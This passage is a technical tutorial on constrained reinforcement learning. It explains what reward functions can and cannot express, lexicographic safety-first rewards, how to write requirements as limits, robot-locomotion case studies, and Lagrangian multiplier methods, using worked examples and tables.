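A reward can express even the requirement in the last row if the state includes some memory, such as the agent's previous action. Suppose the agent earns 1 whenever its new action differs from the previous one. An agent that alternates earns 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which is 9. One that repeats the same action earns nothing, and one that chooses each action by coin toss earns 4.5 on average. Only the behaviour of π12 and π21 is optimal. Bowling and colleagues cite later work by Abel and others that resolves the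 example by expanding the state in this way.

A requirement that fails the reward test may only need memory added to the state. Adding memory is worth trying first when the requirement is about order or consistency, since a small memory usually keeps the number of states manageable. Remembering the previous action expands the two-state environment to five states, including a start state with no previous action. "Always go in the same direction" on a grid of 100 cells needs about 400 states. Requirements that depend on long histories can need far more. Memory also doesn't turn a limit on an average over episodes into a reward, because no single episode contains that average.

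### Goals that depend on the whole occupancy measure

Some goals are hard to state as a list of good and bad policies. For example, a designer may want the agent to explore by visiting state-action pairs as evenly as possible. Entropy, the usual measure of evenness, is highest when all pairs are equally common. In the two-state environment, every deterministic policy has an entropy of 0.998 bits, while the coin-tossing policy reaches the maximum of 1.998 bits.

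No fixed reward makes that policy the only optimal one. Every reward has at least one deterministic optimal policy, but no deterministic policy is best for this requirement. Zahavy and colleagues use this argument to prove that some convex goals have no equivalent reward. A convex goal is to minimise a convex function of the occupancy measure, such as its distance from an expert's. Their paper's title, *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, doesn't contradict the proof because it refers to an algorithm that keeps changing the reward during training.

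Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on several rewards only if the ranking comes from adding those rewards with fixed weights. For example, no single reward can rank a robot's policies by the lower of two scores, say punctuality and politeness, unless one score is never higher than the other. A single reward also cannot express the goal of maximising one total subject to a limit on another, except in trivial cases such as a limit that every policy meets.

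This is a stricter standard than having the right optimal policy. Skalse and Abate defend it on the grounds that trained agents are rarely optimal. For a small problem that an algorithm can solve exactly, a reward with the right optimal policy is enough.

Reward functions also have trouble expressing caution. A designer may prefer a policy that reliably earns 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists usually represent this preference with a utility function in which each extra unit counts for less. But if a new reward function ranks all possible trajectories in the same order as the old one, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, its totals can only be a rescaled and shifted version of the old totals, so it still favours the gamble. There are exceptions in some environments where many trajectories are impossible, but a reward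 function built for one of them may not work elsewhere.

Requirements about what the agent could do are also hard to express as a reward function. An agent can satisfy "always be able to return to the start" without ever going back. In a known environment, the designer can work out which states allow a return and penalise the rest. Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward function expresses this requirement in every environment. An agent sent somewhere unfamiliar would therefore need a different kind of instruction.

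*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective, including alternatives to reward functions. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, it shows whether the first can produce every ranking of policies that the second can. The comparison covers only policies whose actions depend on the current state alone.

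Functions of the occupancy measure are among the most expressive ways to specify behaviour. Unlike rewards, they can express a threshold, such as "succeed at least half the time, with no credit for doing better". They can also express rankings with sudden jumps. Suppose the only requirement is that the agent eventually leaves a room. An agent with no chance of leaving never will, but one with a tiny chance at each step is certain to, so an arbitrarily small change in policy can raise the score from 0 to 1. The discounted total of a reward cannot jump like this because it changes smoothly with the policy.

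"Eventually leave the room" is a requirement in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, with words such as "always", "eventually" and "until". For policies without memory, functions of the occupancy measure can express every such requirement, because two of these policies with the same occupancy measure also produce the same distribution over trajectories, as Subramani and colleagues show.

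If policies can have memory, two of them can have the same occupancy measure even though only one meets a requirement. For example, a mixed policy that tosses one coin per episode to choose between π12 and π21 always satisfies the temporal-logic requirement "each action differs from the one before", while an agent that tosses a coin at every step almost surely violates it. A designer who cares about the order of events should therefore include the relevant history in the state before writing constraints.

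A temporal logic formula is either true or false of a trajectory, so in a deterministic environment it can't strictly rank three deterministic policies, as an ordinary reward can. Long-run average reward, another common objective, isn't affected by anything that happens only near the start, so a robot could injure someone on its first day without lowering its average.

Subramani and colleagues conclude that no formalism is both highly expressive and easy to optimise. The most general functions of the occupancy measure may need a separate reward for each combination of state, action and next state, which means 40,000 rewards for 100 states and four actions. The paper doesn't study how hard each objective is to train. For most designers, the useful part is the list of what each formalism cannot express, because it rules out some choices before training starts.

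### Putting safety first

Functions of the occupancy measure also fail to capture strict priorities. Shakerinava and colleagues consider a designer who ranks any lottery with a chance of one particular unsafe outcome below every lottery without it. They call this preference Safety First. It violates continuity because no improvement in the rest of a lottery can make up for even a slight chance of the unsafe outcome.

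A large penalty doesn't have the same effect. Suppose the penalty for a collision is 1,000,000. An extra collision risk of one in a billion lowers the expected reward by only 0.001, so the agent will accept it for a reward of 0.01. Whatever the penalty, the agent will accept a small enough risk. In a known environment with finitely many states and actions, however, a large enough penalty can make the right policy optimal, because there are only finitely many deterministic policies, so the gaps between their risks can't be arbitrarily small. Shakerinava and colleagues likewise accept that a single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

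Their general solution is a lexicographic reward, a list of numbers in order of priority. The agent compares policies by the first number and uses the second only to break ties. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences that satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence have utilities of this form, even without continuity, but his theorem doesn't give the length of the list. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that two numbers are enough for Safety First if the designer's preferences among safe outcomes satisfy continuity.

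At each ordinary step the agent receives (0, r), where r is the usual reward. The unsafe event gives (−1, 0) and ends the episode. The expected total of the first number is therefore minus the probability of harm. Suppose a delivery robot can choose from three routes:

| Route | Probability of harm | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Main road | 0.10% | 12 |
| Side street | 0.10% | 10 |
| Footpath | 0.09% | 1 |

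The robot takes the footpath. If the footpath is closed, it takes the main road, because the other two routes are equally safe and it earns more on the main road.

Lexicographic rewards keep two properties of ordinary rewards that CMDPs lose. There is always a deterministic optimal policy, and the same policy is optimal from every starting state.

| | One reward | Lexicographic rewards | CMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
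| Satisfies independence | Yes | Yes | Not always |
| Satisfies continuity | Yes | Not always | Not always |
| Always has a deterministic optimal policy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Always has one policy that is optimal from every start | Yes | Yes | No |

The difference comes from independence, which lets the agent choose the best action in each state without considering what it would have done if things had gone differently. In a CMDP, all possible courses of events share one allowance. A robot limited to one collision in a thousand trips can take more risks in the rain if it is more careful in the sun, so its best behaviour in the rain depends on how often the sun shines. A robot with lexicographic rewards takes as little risk as it can in both.

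This theorem requires a discount factor below 1 for every number in the list, but the probability of harm in the safety example is not discounted, because a collision tomorrow is as bad as one today. To apply the theorem as it stands, the designer would have to discount later harm slightly, which would give the agent a reason to postpone harm.

A more practical problem is that a lexicographic agent will give up any amount of reward for the slightest gain in safety. If leaving the depot carries any risk, the delivery robot will stay there forever. A constraint that allows a small risk lets it make deliveries. A constraint that allows no risk gives the same result as lexicographic rewards wherever zero risk is possible. If some risk is unavoidable, no policy meets that constraint, but the lexicographic agent can still choose the least dangerous option.

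Exact ties are also rare when the agent has to estimate risks from experience, so the second number may hardly ever matter. Some algorithms therefore allow a little slack in the first number before comparing the second. The designer must then decide how much extra risk to accept, which is the same decision as setting a limit.

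## Writing requirements as measurable limits

A designer can turn requirements into constraints in five steps:

1. Name the events that matter, such as standing in lava.
2. Write an indicator for each event. This is a function that returns 1 at every step where the event happens and 0 at every other step.
3. Choose a threshold for how often the event may happen, such as on 1% of steps.
4. Decide what the agent should still maximise, if anything.
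5. Check that some policy can meet all the limits together.

*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2022) develops an approach of this kind for computer-controlled characters in video games. Such characters may reach their goal in ways that look wrong to players. In a blog post of the same title, Roy and Romoff (2022) show one that jumps for no reason and keeps swinging its view around. They suggest a 10% limit on jumping so that the character can still jump when it has to.

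### Why penalty weights are hard to find

The usual alternative is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an unwanted event happens. Roy and colleagues tested how hard it is to choose the penalties. In their Arena environment, an agent earns a reward for reaching a goal tile and small rewards for getting closer to it. It must also look at a marker 90% of the time, stay out of lava 99% of the time and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time.

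One experiment used seven sizes for each penalty, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained an agent for 3 million steps with every combination of sizes.

| Requirements | Training runs | Runs that met the limits and did well at the task |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Many |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

Each new requirement multiplies the number of runs by seven, so five requirements would take 16,807 runs. One successful run used penalties of 0.1 and 2, and the other used 0.25 and 1. Nobody could have worked out these penalties from the required rates of 90% and 99%. A finer grid or an experienced engineer might have found a solution for all three requirements, but working combinations become rarer as requirements are added.

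### From totals to probabilities

A CMDP limits the expected discounted total of a cost, and a sensible limit is hard to guess. Roy and colleagues mention an earlier team that had to train an unconstrained agent just to find the typical range of its costs.

Indicators make the totals easier to interpret. If I(s, a) is the indicator for standing in lava, its expected discounted total is the part of the occupancy measure that falls on lava. The whole measure adds up to 1/(1 − γ), so multiplying by 1 − γ gives a number between 0 and 1:

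(1 − γ) · Σ ρ(s, a) · I(s, a) = probability of being in lava at a randomly drawn step

Earlier steps are more likely to be drawn because discounting gives them more weight. To limit the probability of drawing a step in lava to 1%, the designer sets the limit on the discounted total to 0.01/(1 − γ), which is 0.1 for a discount factor of 0.9 and 1 for a discount factor of 0.99. During training, Roy and colleagues count all recent steps equally, so 20 steps in lava out of 2,000 are 1%.

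The designer can reverse an indicator by subtracting it from 1, so "look at the marker at least 90% of the time" becomes "look away at most 10% of the time". Turning a penalty into a bonus is riskier, because the agent can then gain by prolonging the episode.

An indicator doesn't measure severity, so a motor that slightly exceeds its torque limit counts the same as one that exceeds it by half. A designer who cares about the difference can add another indicator for large excesses, with a stricter threshold.

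### How the constrained agents did

Roy and colleagues then trained agents with limits instead of fixed penalties, using an algorithm that adjusts the penalty weights automatically. They tested it in the Arena and in OpenWorld, a much larger map with buildings, mountains, lava and 50 jump pads.

| | Arena | OpenWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Looking away from the marker | At most 10% | At most 10% |
| Off the ground | At most 40% | At most 40% |
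| In lava | At most 1% | At most 0.1% |
| Below the minimum energy | At most 1% | At most 1% |
| Above the speed limit | At most 1% | No limit |
| Reaching the goal | At least 99% | At least 80% |

In the Arena, an agent given none of the five behavioural limits quickly learned to reach the goal but broke all of them. Agents given only one limit each met it and solved the task within 3 million steps. An agent given all five met them but had not learned to reach the goal after 10 million steps. It had settled into a trivial behaviour that it could hardly change without breaking a limit.

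The solution was to make success a limit too, requiring the agent to reach the goal in at least 99% of episodes. The agent could then break other limits temporarily during training, but it ended up meeting all of them and reaching the goal. It learned even faster when a shortfall in success also raised the weight on the main reward. Roy and colleagues call this a bootstrap constraint. With this addition, an agent in OpenWorld also completed its task within the limits, after up to 50 million steps.

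The comparison with penalties isn't quite fair, because each agent in the penalty search had only 3 million steps. But the 343 runs used over a billion steps in total, about a hundred times as many as one constrained run with five limits. A more serious reservation is that the limits alone were not enough. If a designer lists only what the agent must avoid, the agent may avoid doing the task as well.

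### Constraints in place of reward terms in robotics

Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) report in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* that rewards for legged robots often have ten or more terms, and that tuning their weights can take months. They kept three terms, for following the commanded velocity, using little torque and moving smoothly, and turned joint limits, body contact, gait and other requirements into constraints. With this method they trained controllers for six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot, adjusting only one reward weight between robots. The constraints were easier to carry over because many of them have physical units, and some came straight from the robots' description files.

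Roux, Chane-Sane and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion*, went further with Bolt, a two-legged robot with no arms and pointed feet. The reward measures only how well Bolt follows the commanded velocity. Every other requirement is a limit on the probability of an event, such as a knee touching the ground. To switch from walking to jumping, the designer replaces the constraint that exactly one foot touches the ground with one that requires none or both. The robot must then be retrained, but the designer doesn't need to write a reward for jumping.

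In *Constraints as Rewards*, Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues at Sony (2025) removed the reward altogether and used constraints to train a robot with six telescopic legs to stand up from a random pose. Some constraints apply throughout the episode, such as never swinging a leg faster than 2 radians per second. Others apply only at the last step, such as ending in the target pose. These last-step constraints leave open how the robot gets up, but they require the state to include the time.

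Ishihara and colleagues tried five hand-written rewards in simulation, and none made the robot stand up, but constraints on the final pose and on falling did. The researchers don't claim that no reward would work. After they added constraints on body contact, leg speed and tilt, the real robot stood up from all 19 poses they tried. In simulation, the tilt constraint reduced the final tilt from about 4 or 5 degrees to less than 0.1 degrees.

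Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ECO*, used a limit to save energy on BRUCE, a humanoid robot 70 cm tall. They first tried a range of energy penalties. Small ones saved little energy and large ones made the robot fall. They then limited energy use to 60 joules over 24 seconds, or 2.5 watts, and added a constraint that made the left and right legs move symmetrically. On the real robot, walking at about 0.12 metres per second, the motors used:

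| Controller | Average motor power |
|---|---|
| Trained with an energy limit | 1.75 W |
| Trained with an energy penalty | 3.91 W |
| Model predictive control, which plans ahead with a model of the robot | 9.12 W |

These are averages over ten runs of ten seconds, which Huang and colleagues selected from a larger set to match the speeds, so the exact ratios may not hold elsewhere. Their reward still had 12 terms with hand-set weights. When they turned three of these terms into constraints, the robot stayed upright for less time and never met the limit on hitting itself. They suggest that a humanoid has fewer ways to keep its balance than a four-legged robot, which leaves less room for extra constraints.

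*Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) describes a compromise for walking robots that keeps the requirements in the reward as penalties but adapts their weights during training.

### The shapes a limit can take

A limit on how often an event happens is a linear constraint on the occupancy measure. Other requirements need nonlinear constraints. *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros, 2024) gives several examples. The formulas below use the rescaled occupancy measure, d(s, a) = (1 − γ) · ρ(s, a).

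| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| An event is rare | Σ d(s, a) · I(s, a) ≤ ε |
| The agent behaves much like an expert with measure e | √( Σ (d(s, a) − e(s, a))² ) ≤ ε |
| Behaviour is varied (minimum entropy) | −Σ d(s, a) · log₂ d(s, a) ≥ h |
| The agent visits n places almost evenly, where v(x) is the share of time in place x | √( Σ (v(x) − 1/n)² ) ≤ ε |
| A mistake in the estimated cost c does little damage | Σ d(s, a) · (c′(s, a) − c(s, a)) ≤ ε for every possible true cost c′ |

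The threshold ε for closeness to an expert is hard to choose without an example. Suppose the expert in the two-state environment follows π12 and ε is 0.1. An agent that copies the expert exactly in s0 can then take the other action on about 15% of its visits to s1 and still meet the requirement. The expert's measure usually has to come from demonstrations, which have their own problems.

A minimum entropy of 1.5 bits rules out all four deterministic policies. An agent that is equally random in both states must choose its less common action at least 11% of the time. Grontas and colleagues print the entropy formula without its minus sign, so a designer who copies it from there will get the wrong sign.

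Miryoosefi and colleagues used the limit on uneven visiting in their grid world, with ε set to 0.12. If an agent divides its time equally among k of n places, its distance from uniform visiting is √(1/k − 1/n). With 30 places, an agent must therefore visit at least 21 of them to stay within the limit.

The curved limits must be convex, so they can require an agent to stay close to an expert but not to behave differently from one. The second requirement is not convex because choosing at random between two policies that each satisfy it could match the expert on average.

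### Choosing the form of a limit

A rate per step suits behaviour that goes on all the time, such as where the agent looks. It is a poor measure of events that matter each time they happen. A delivery robot that hits one person per trip can halve its collision rate per step by driving at half speed. Its designer should limit the expected number of collisions per trip instead.

Totals also suit anything that runs out or builds up, such as energy or wear, but discounting can change what they measure. Huang and colleagues define their energy limit as a discounted total with a factor of 0.9, but calculate its threshold as 2.5 watts over the full 24 seconds. Their robot makes 100 decisions a second, so this discount factor would put almost 90% of the weight on the first fifth of a second. To limit energy over a whole walk, a designer should leave the total undiscounted or limit average power.

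A designer can limit either the average of a physical quantity, such as speed or height, or how often it goes out of range. Kim and colleagues limit the average speed at which feet slide, because some sliding is unavoidable on slippery ground. For a robot passing under an obstacle, they recommend limiting the probability of being too high, because the robot has to stay low at every step. A limit on the average can still allow dangerous peaks. If a foot slides at 2 metres per second on 1% of steps and doesn't slide on the rest, its average sliding speed is only 0.02 metres per second.

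A requirement should be a limit if meeting it is enough, and an objective if more is always better. Ishihara and colleagues acknowledge that constraints alone don't suit a task such as walking as fast as possible. A designer can also search for the strictest limit that still works. An ordinary agent used 100 joules, so Huang and colleagues tried limits of 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 joules. They chose 60 as the best compromise between saving energy and walking steadily, though a finer search could reach 50. Miryoosefi and colleagues suggest maximising a reward by using binary search to find its highest attainable value. Both methods require solving several constrained problems instead of one.

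### Tight and loose thresholds

Kim and colleagues found that a limit of zero on dangerous behaviour was hard to meet in environments with randomness, so they used small positive limits instead. The robot that Ishihara and colleagues trained touched the floor with its body 0.6% of the time in simulation, despite a limit of zero.

Very small thresholds are also hard to measure. In OpenWorld, Roy and colleagues allowed the agent to be in lava on at most 0.1% of steps and estimated the rate from batches of 5,000 steps. An agent exactly at the limit would average five steps in lava per batch, but any one batch could easily have two or eight by chance.

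A loose threshold makes training easier, but the agent may use the whole allowance. If lava is a shortcut, an agent allowed to spend 1% of its time there will probably do so. The threshold should therefore be a rate that the designer would accept. A threshold that the agent would meet anyway has no effect. Miryoosefi and colleagues chose 0.12 for uneven visiting partly because their agent exceeded it when they left the limit out.

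### Checking that the limits are compatible

Simple arithmetic can reveal some conflicts between requirements. If an agent must look at a marker on 90% of steps and recharge on 20%, but can't see the marker while recharging, no policy can meet both requirements because they add up to 110% of steps.

When the transition probabilities are known, an algorithm can check whether all the limits can be met together. Grontas and colleagues' algorithm also finds the smallest shift in the limits that would make them compatible, which helps the designer decide what to relax. They tested it on a grid with 625 cells and 45 obstacles, where 5% of moves go in a random direction. The agent had to reach its destination within a loose limit on path length. This was possible with a collision limit of 0.001 or 0.0002, but not 0.00002.

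When limits are incompatible, the algorithm still returns the policy that comes closest to meeting them, but that policy may not be a sensible compromise. When Grontas and colleagues also tightened the limit on path length, the agent seemed to choose at random between taking an unsafe route to the destination and wandering around a safe area.

In an unknown environment, the designer can train with each limit alone and then add them one by one. Failure doesn't prove that the limits conflict. The Arena agent's task seemed impossible when it never reached its goal under five limits, but training with a sixth limit showed that it was possible. But a limit that really is impossible can ruin training. When Roy and colleagues required an agent never to touch the ground, the penalty weight kept growing until the agent's performance collapsed. Kim and colleagues reduce this risk by starting each limit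 near what the current policy achieves and tightening it as the policy improves.

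## Training with penalty weights that adjust themselves

Suppose that in the two-state environment each use of a2 earns a reward of 1, but the agent may use a2 at most 4 times in expectation, with later uses discounted as before. The four deterministic policies use it 0, 4.74, 5.26 and 10 times, so only π11 meets the limit, and it earns nothing. An agent that takes a2 with 40% probability at every step uses it 4 times and earns 4, the most the limit allows. As in the earlier CMDP example, the best policy has to randomise because the limit falls between the corners of the polytope.

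### Solving a known environment

If the designer knows the transition probabilities, a linear programming solver can find the best policy without any training. The unknowns are the four entries of the occupancy measure:

maximise ρ(s0, a2) + ρ(s1, a2), subject to

- ρ(s0, a1) + ρ(s0, a2) = 1 + 0.9 · (ρ(s1, a1) + ρ(s1, a2))
- ρ(s1, a1) + ρ(s1, a2) = 0.9 · (ρ(s0, a1) + ρ(s0, a2))
- ρ(s0, a2) + ρ(s1, a2) ≤ 4
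- no entry is negative

One solution is (1.26, 4, 4.74, 0), in the same order as before. Dividing each entry by the visits to its state gives a policy that takes a2 in s0 with probability 0.76 and never takes it in s1. This policy earns 4, the same as the policy that takes a2 40% of the time in every state.

This solution randomises in only one state, which reflects a general property of linear programs. If a linear program has an optimal solution, it has one with no more non-zero entries than equations and limits combined. Here there are two flow equations and one limit, so three non-zero entries are enough. Each visited state needs at least one, which leaves only one for a second action. In general, a CMDP with K limits has an optimal policy that mixes actions in at most K states.

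The solver can also put a price on the limit. Every linear program has a companion problem, its dual. Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, write out the dual of a CMDP, which has one unknown value for each state and one Lagrange multiplier λ for each limit. In the example it comes down to choosing λ ≥ 0 to minimise

max(0, 10 · (1 − λ)) + 4 · λ

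The first term is the most the agent could earn if λ were subtracted from its reward for each a2. The second is λ times the limit of 4. The sum is 10 when λ is 0, 4 when λ is 1, and 8 when λ is 2. Its minimum of 4 equals the best reward in the original problem. This equality, known as strong duality, holds for CMDPs in general as long as some policy meets the limits. The multiplier of 1 is also the extra reward the agent could earn if the limit were raised from 4 to 5.

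Solving a CMDP again for every new starting distribution is slow. Tercan and Ozay use the dual solution for one starting distribution (its state values and multipliers) to calculate an upper limit on the reward any policy could achieve from another. A designer can compare this limit with the reward the existing policy achieves there and decide whether to solve the problem again.

Requiring a deterministic policy makes the problem much harder. A designer may want one because random decisions are difficult to explain or reproduce. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, shows that checking whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard, so a fast method would also solve many other hard problems. The proof treats the towns on a map as states and the roads between them as actions. The agent earns 1 whenever it leaves its home town. An upper and a lower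 limit together force its discounted total to equal the value for returning home every N steps, where N is the number of towns. A deterministic policy can meet both limits only by visiting every town exactly once before returning home, and finding such a tour is a classic hard problem.

### From a limit to a moving penalty

A linear program needs the transition probabilities and has an unknown for every state-action pair, so it is no use for a robot with a camera or for a language model. Learning algorithms usually turn each limit into a penalty and adjust its weight during training. They start from a function called the Lagrangian:

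L(π, λ) = J(π) − Σ λᵢ · (Cᵢ(π) − dᵢ)

Here J(π) is the policy's expected total reward, Cᵢ(π) is its expected total of cost i, and dᵢ is the limit on that cost. The constrained problem is then the same as finding

the maximum over π of the minimum over λ ≥ 0 of L(π, λ)

To see why, suppose an opponent sees the policy and then chooses the multipliers that make L as small as possible. If the policy exceeds a limit, the opponent can raise that limit's multiplier indefinitely and drive L to minus infinity. If the policy meets every limit, the opponent can do no better than set the multipliers to zero, which leaves J(π). The policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the best one within the limits. That policy and the multipliers that solve the dual form a saddle point, where neither side can gain by changing its choice alone.

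While the multipliers stay fixed, the terms λᵢ · dᵢ are the same for every policy, so the agent faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the combined reward

r(s, a) − Σ λᵢ · cᵢ(s, a)

Any standard algorithm can work on this reward. After some training, the designer's program measures the costs and updates each multiplier:

λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ + η · (Cᵢ(π) − dᵢ))

The step size η controls how fast the multiplier moves. Clipping the multiplier at zero keeps it from becoming negative, which would reward the agent for incurring the cost. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price of violating the constraint. The price rises when the agent exceeds its limit and falls when the agent is below it.

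Here is the two-state example with a step size of 0.1, assuming that the agent finds the best policy for the combined reward in each round:

| Round | Multiplier | Combined reward per a2 | Agent takes a2 | Discounted uses | Change in multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Always | 10 | +0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Always | 10 | +0.6 |
| 3 | 1.2 | −0.2 | Never | 0 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | Always | 10 | +0.6 |
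| 5 | 1.4 | −0.4 | Never | 0 | −0.4 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 0 | Never (a tie) | 0 | −0.4 |

The multiplier then returns to 0.6, and rounds 2 to 6 repeat forever. The agent takes a2 in two of every five rounds, which gives the right average of 4 uses. Breaking the tie the other way leads to a different five-round cycle with the same average. But in every round the agent either exceeds the limit by 6 or leaves its whole allowance unused.

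A smaller step size would keep the multiplier closer to 1, but the agent would still switch between always and never taking a2, because it is indifferent only when the multiplier is exactly 1.

The average comes out right because the multiplier accumulates violations. Each update adds at least η times the excess, so the total excess is at most the current multiplier divided by η. In this run the multiplier never goes above 1.4, so the total excess never goes above 14 uses. After a thousand rounds, the average is at most 0.014 over the limit.

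### Why the last policy can be the wrong one

Designers normally keep the last policy from training, which here would be either π22 or π11. Fixing the multiplier at 1 wouldn't help, because every policy would then be optimal.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares this to rock, paper, scissors. Against an opponent who plays at random, every strategy wins equally often, but only random play leaves the opponent nothing to exploit. Similarly, only a policy that uses a2 exactly 4 times leaves the multiplier unchanged.

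One solution is a mixed policy, which keeps all the past policies and draws one at random for each episode. It meets the limit on average, but in 40% of episodes the agent would use a2 at every step. The designer can instead average the policies' occupancy measures, then divide the average for each state-action pair by the total for that state. This gives a single policy, which here takes a2 with probability 40% at each step. That is easy with a table of states but much harder with neural networks, because averaging the weights of two networks doesn't average their behaviour.

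Two early methods for neural networks are still common baselines. Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced constrained policy optimisation (CPO) in 2017. At each update, CPO estimates how small changes to the policy would affect reward and cost, then makes the change that raises reward most while staying within the cost limit and within a "trust region" where the estimates are reliable. If no change meets both conditions, it just reduces the cost. In 2019, Chen Tessler and colleagues published reward constrained policy optimisation, which keeps the moving multiplier and subtracts the weighted cost from the reward at every step. It changes the multiplier more slowly than the policy, so the policy has time to adapt. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, CPO stays close to its limits, but adding a multiplier to a standard algorithm such as PPO is simpler.

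The blog post argues that the multiplier should change faster than the policy, the reverse of the usual choice. In its simulation, an agent chooses between two actions and must take the less rewarding one at least half the time. The policy settled on taking each action half the time when it changed more slowly than the multiplier. With the usual choice, the multiplier settled but the policy kept swinging between its extremes. The example has only one state and no noise, and according to the post, there is no known full analysis for larger problems.

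Other researchers try to make the slow multiplier respond better. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) compares the multiplier to an integral controller, which lags because it reacts only to accumulated error. The penalty is still low when the policy becomes unsafe and still high after it has become safe, so training alternates between violations and excessive caution. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same explanation and finds that the problem gets worse when a neural network has to supply a separate multiplier for each state. In 2020, Adam Stooke and colleagues added terms that respond to the present violation and to how fast it is changing. This reduced the swings in experiments, though without a guarantee.

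A multiplier can also grow too large. If the agent takes a long time to discover how to meet a limit, the penalty may become so big that each update wrecks the policy. Roy and colleagues prevent this in their video-game agents by turning the multipliers into shares that add up to 1:

λₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(a₀) + Σⱼ exp(zⱼ))

Training adjusts zₖ instead of λₖ, and the task reward gets the remaining share of the weight. If a₀ is 0 and a single limit has z = 3, the limit gets 95% of the weight and the reward gets 5%, so a limit can dominate without making the updates larger. However, if five limits all have z = 3, the reward keeps only 1%, which helps explain why Roy and colleagues had to make task success a limit as well.

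### Slack that hides violations

Once the agent in the worked run reaches its cycle, it does perfectly by the usual measure of regret. In every five rounds, it exceeds the limit by 6 twice and stays 4 below it three times, so the differences add up to zero. Its average reward of 4 also matches the best policy's. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) pointed out that the guarantees for Lagrangian methods allowed this kind of cancellation.

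If the agent learns in the real world, slack in one episode doesn't undo the damage in another. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a vehicle that crashes into a wall and then drives too cautiously in the next episode. The paper uses a stricter measure, strong regret, which adds up the violations and ignores the slack. The agent in the worked run adds 12 to its strong regret in every cycle, so the total grows in proportion to the number of rounds. In a simulator the violations do no harm, but the swings that cause them still leave the designer with a bad final policy.

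Two changes to the method stop the swings. The first adds a penalty that grows with the square of the excess over the limit. This is known as the augmented Lagrangian, and Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) build their algorithm on it in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. In round 2 of the example, one more use of a2 still earns 1, but its penalty is now 0.6 plus 0.1 for each use already over the limit. The agent therefore stops at 8 uses, which is 4 over the limit. The multiplier then rises to exactly 1, and the agent settles at 4 uses.

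The second change, from the 2024 paper, gives the agent a small reward for randomness, measured by entropy, and shrinks the multiplier slightly at each update. A small change in the multiplier then causes a gradual change in behaviour instead of a jump. This table shows the discounted uses of a2 in each round of the example, with an entropy weight of 0.2 for the second method:

| Round | Plain multiplier | With a squared penalty | With an entropy reward |
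|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9.9 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 8.8 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 0 | 4 | 4.2 |

The entropy method ends up 5% over the limit because its extra terms slightly change the problem. Shrinking these terms reduces the error, but the agent then responds more sharply to the multiplier, so the updates have to be smaller too. The squared penalty is exact but harder to compute with, because the agent's objective is no longer a sum of rewards and each round requires solving a series of ordinary problems.

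Both papers prove that, in environments with finitely many states and actions, strong regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. With the squared penalty, it grows roughly with the square root of that number, so violations above any given size become rare. The squared-penalty algorithm must be given a policy that stays strictly within the limits, and the margin by which it does so, whereas the entropy method only requires that such a policy exist.

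*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) proves the stronger result that, with high probability, every policy its algorithm tries during learning meets the limits. The algorithm starts from a known safe policy, such as a slow rule-based driver, and explores only policies that would be safe even if the uncertain costs were as high as the data allow. If no safe policy is known, the algorithm has to find one, and the total violation stays below a constant however long training lasts. Even this guarantee covers only expected costs, so individual episodes can still exceed the limits.

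### Whether a constraint is just a penalty

Once the multipliers settle, the agent is maximising its reward minus a fixed penalty, so the designer could arguably have used that penalty from the start. Strong duality partly supports this objection to adjusting them. If some policy can meet a limit with room to spare, there is a multiplier for which the best policy within that limit also maximises the combined reward.

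The right weight is hard to find because it depends on the reward, the environment and the limit together. If the reward for a2 doubles in the two-state example, the limit of 4 stays the same but the right penalty rises from 1 to 2. A designer who chose the penalty by hand would have to search again, and the search by Roy and colleagues shows how poorly this can work with three requirements. Adjusting the multiplier during training does the search within a single run.

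Fixed penalties can also leave ties between policies, but this matters less in practice than in theory because many algorithms reward entropy. With the entropy weight of 0.2, each penalty makes only one policy optimal, and a fixed penalty of 1.08 makes the agent take a2 40% of the time. The designer must still choose the penalty precisely, since a penalty of 1 gives 50% and a penalty of 1.2 gives 27%.

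A fixed penalty is still better if the designer knows how much reward to subtract for each unit of a resource, such as the price of the electricity a robot uses. A limit on electricity would stop the robot from doing profitable work once it had used up its allowance.

### Limiting harm from language models

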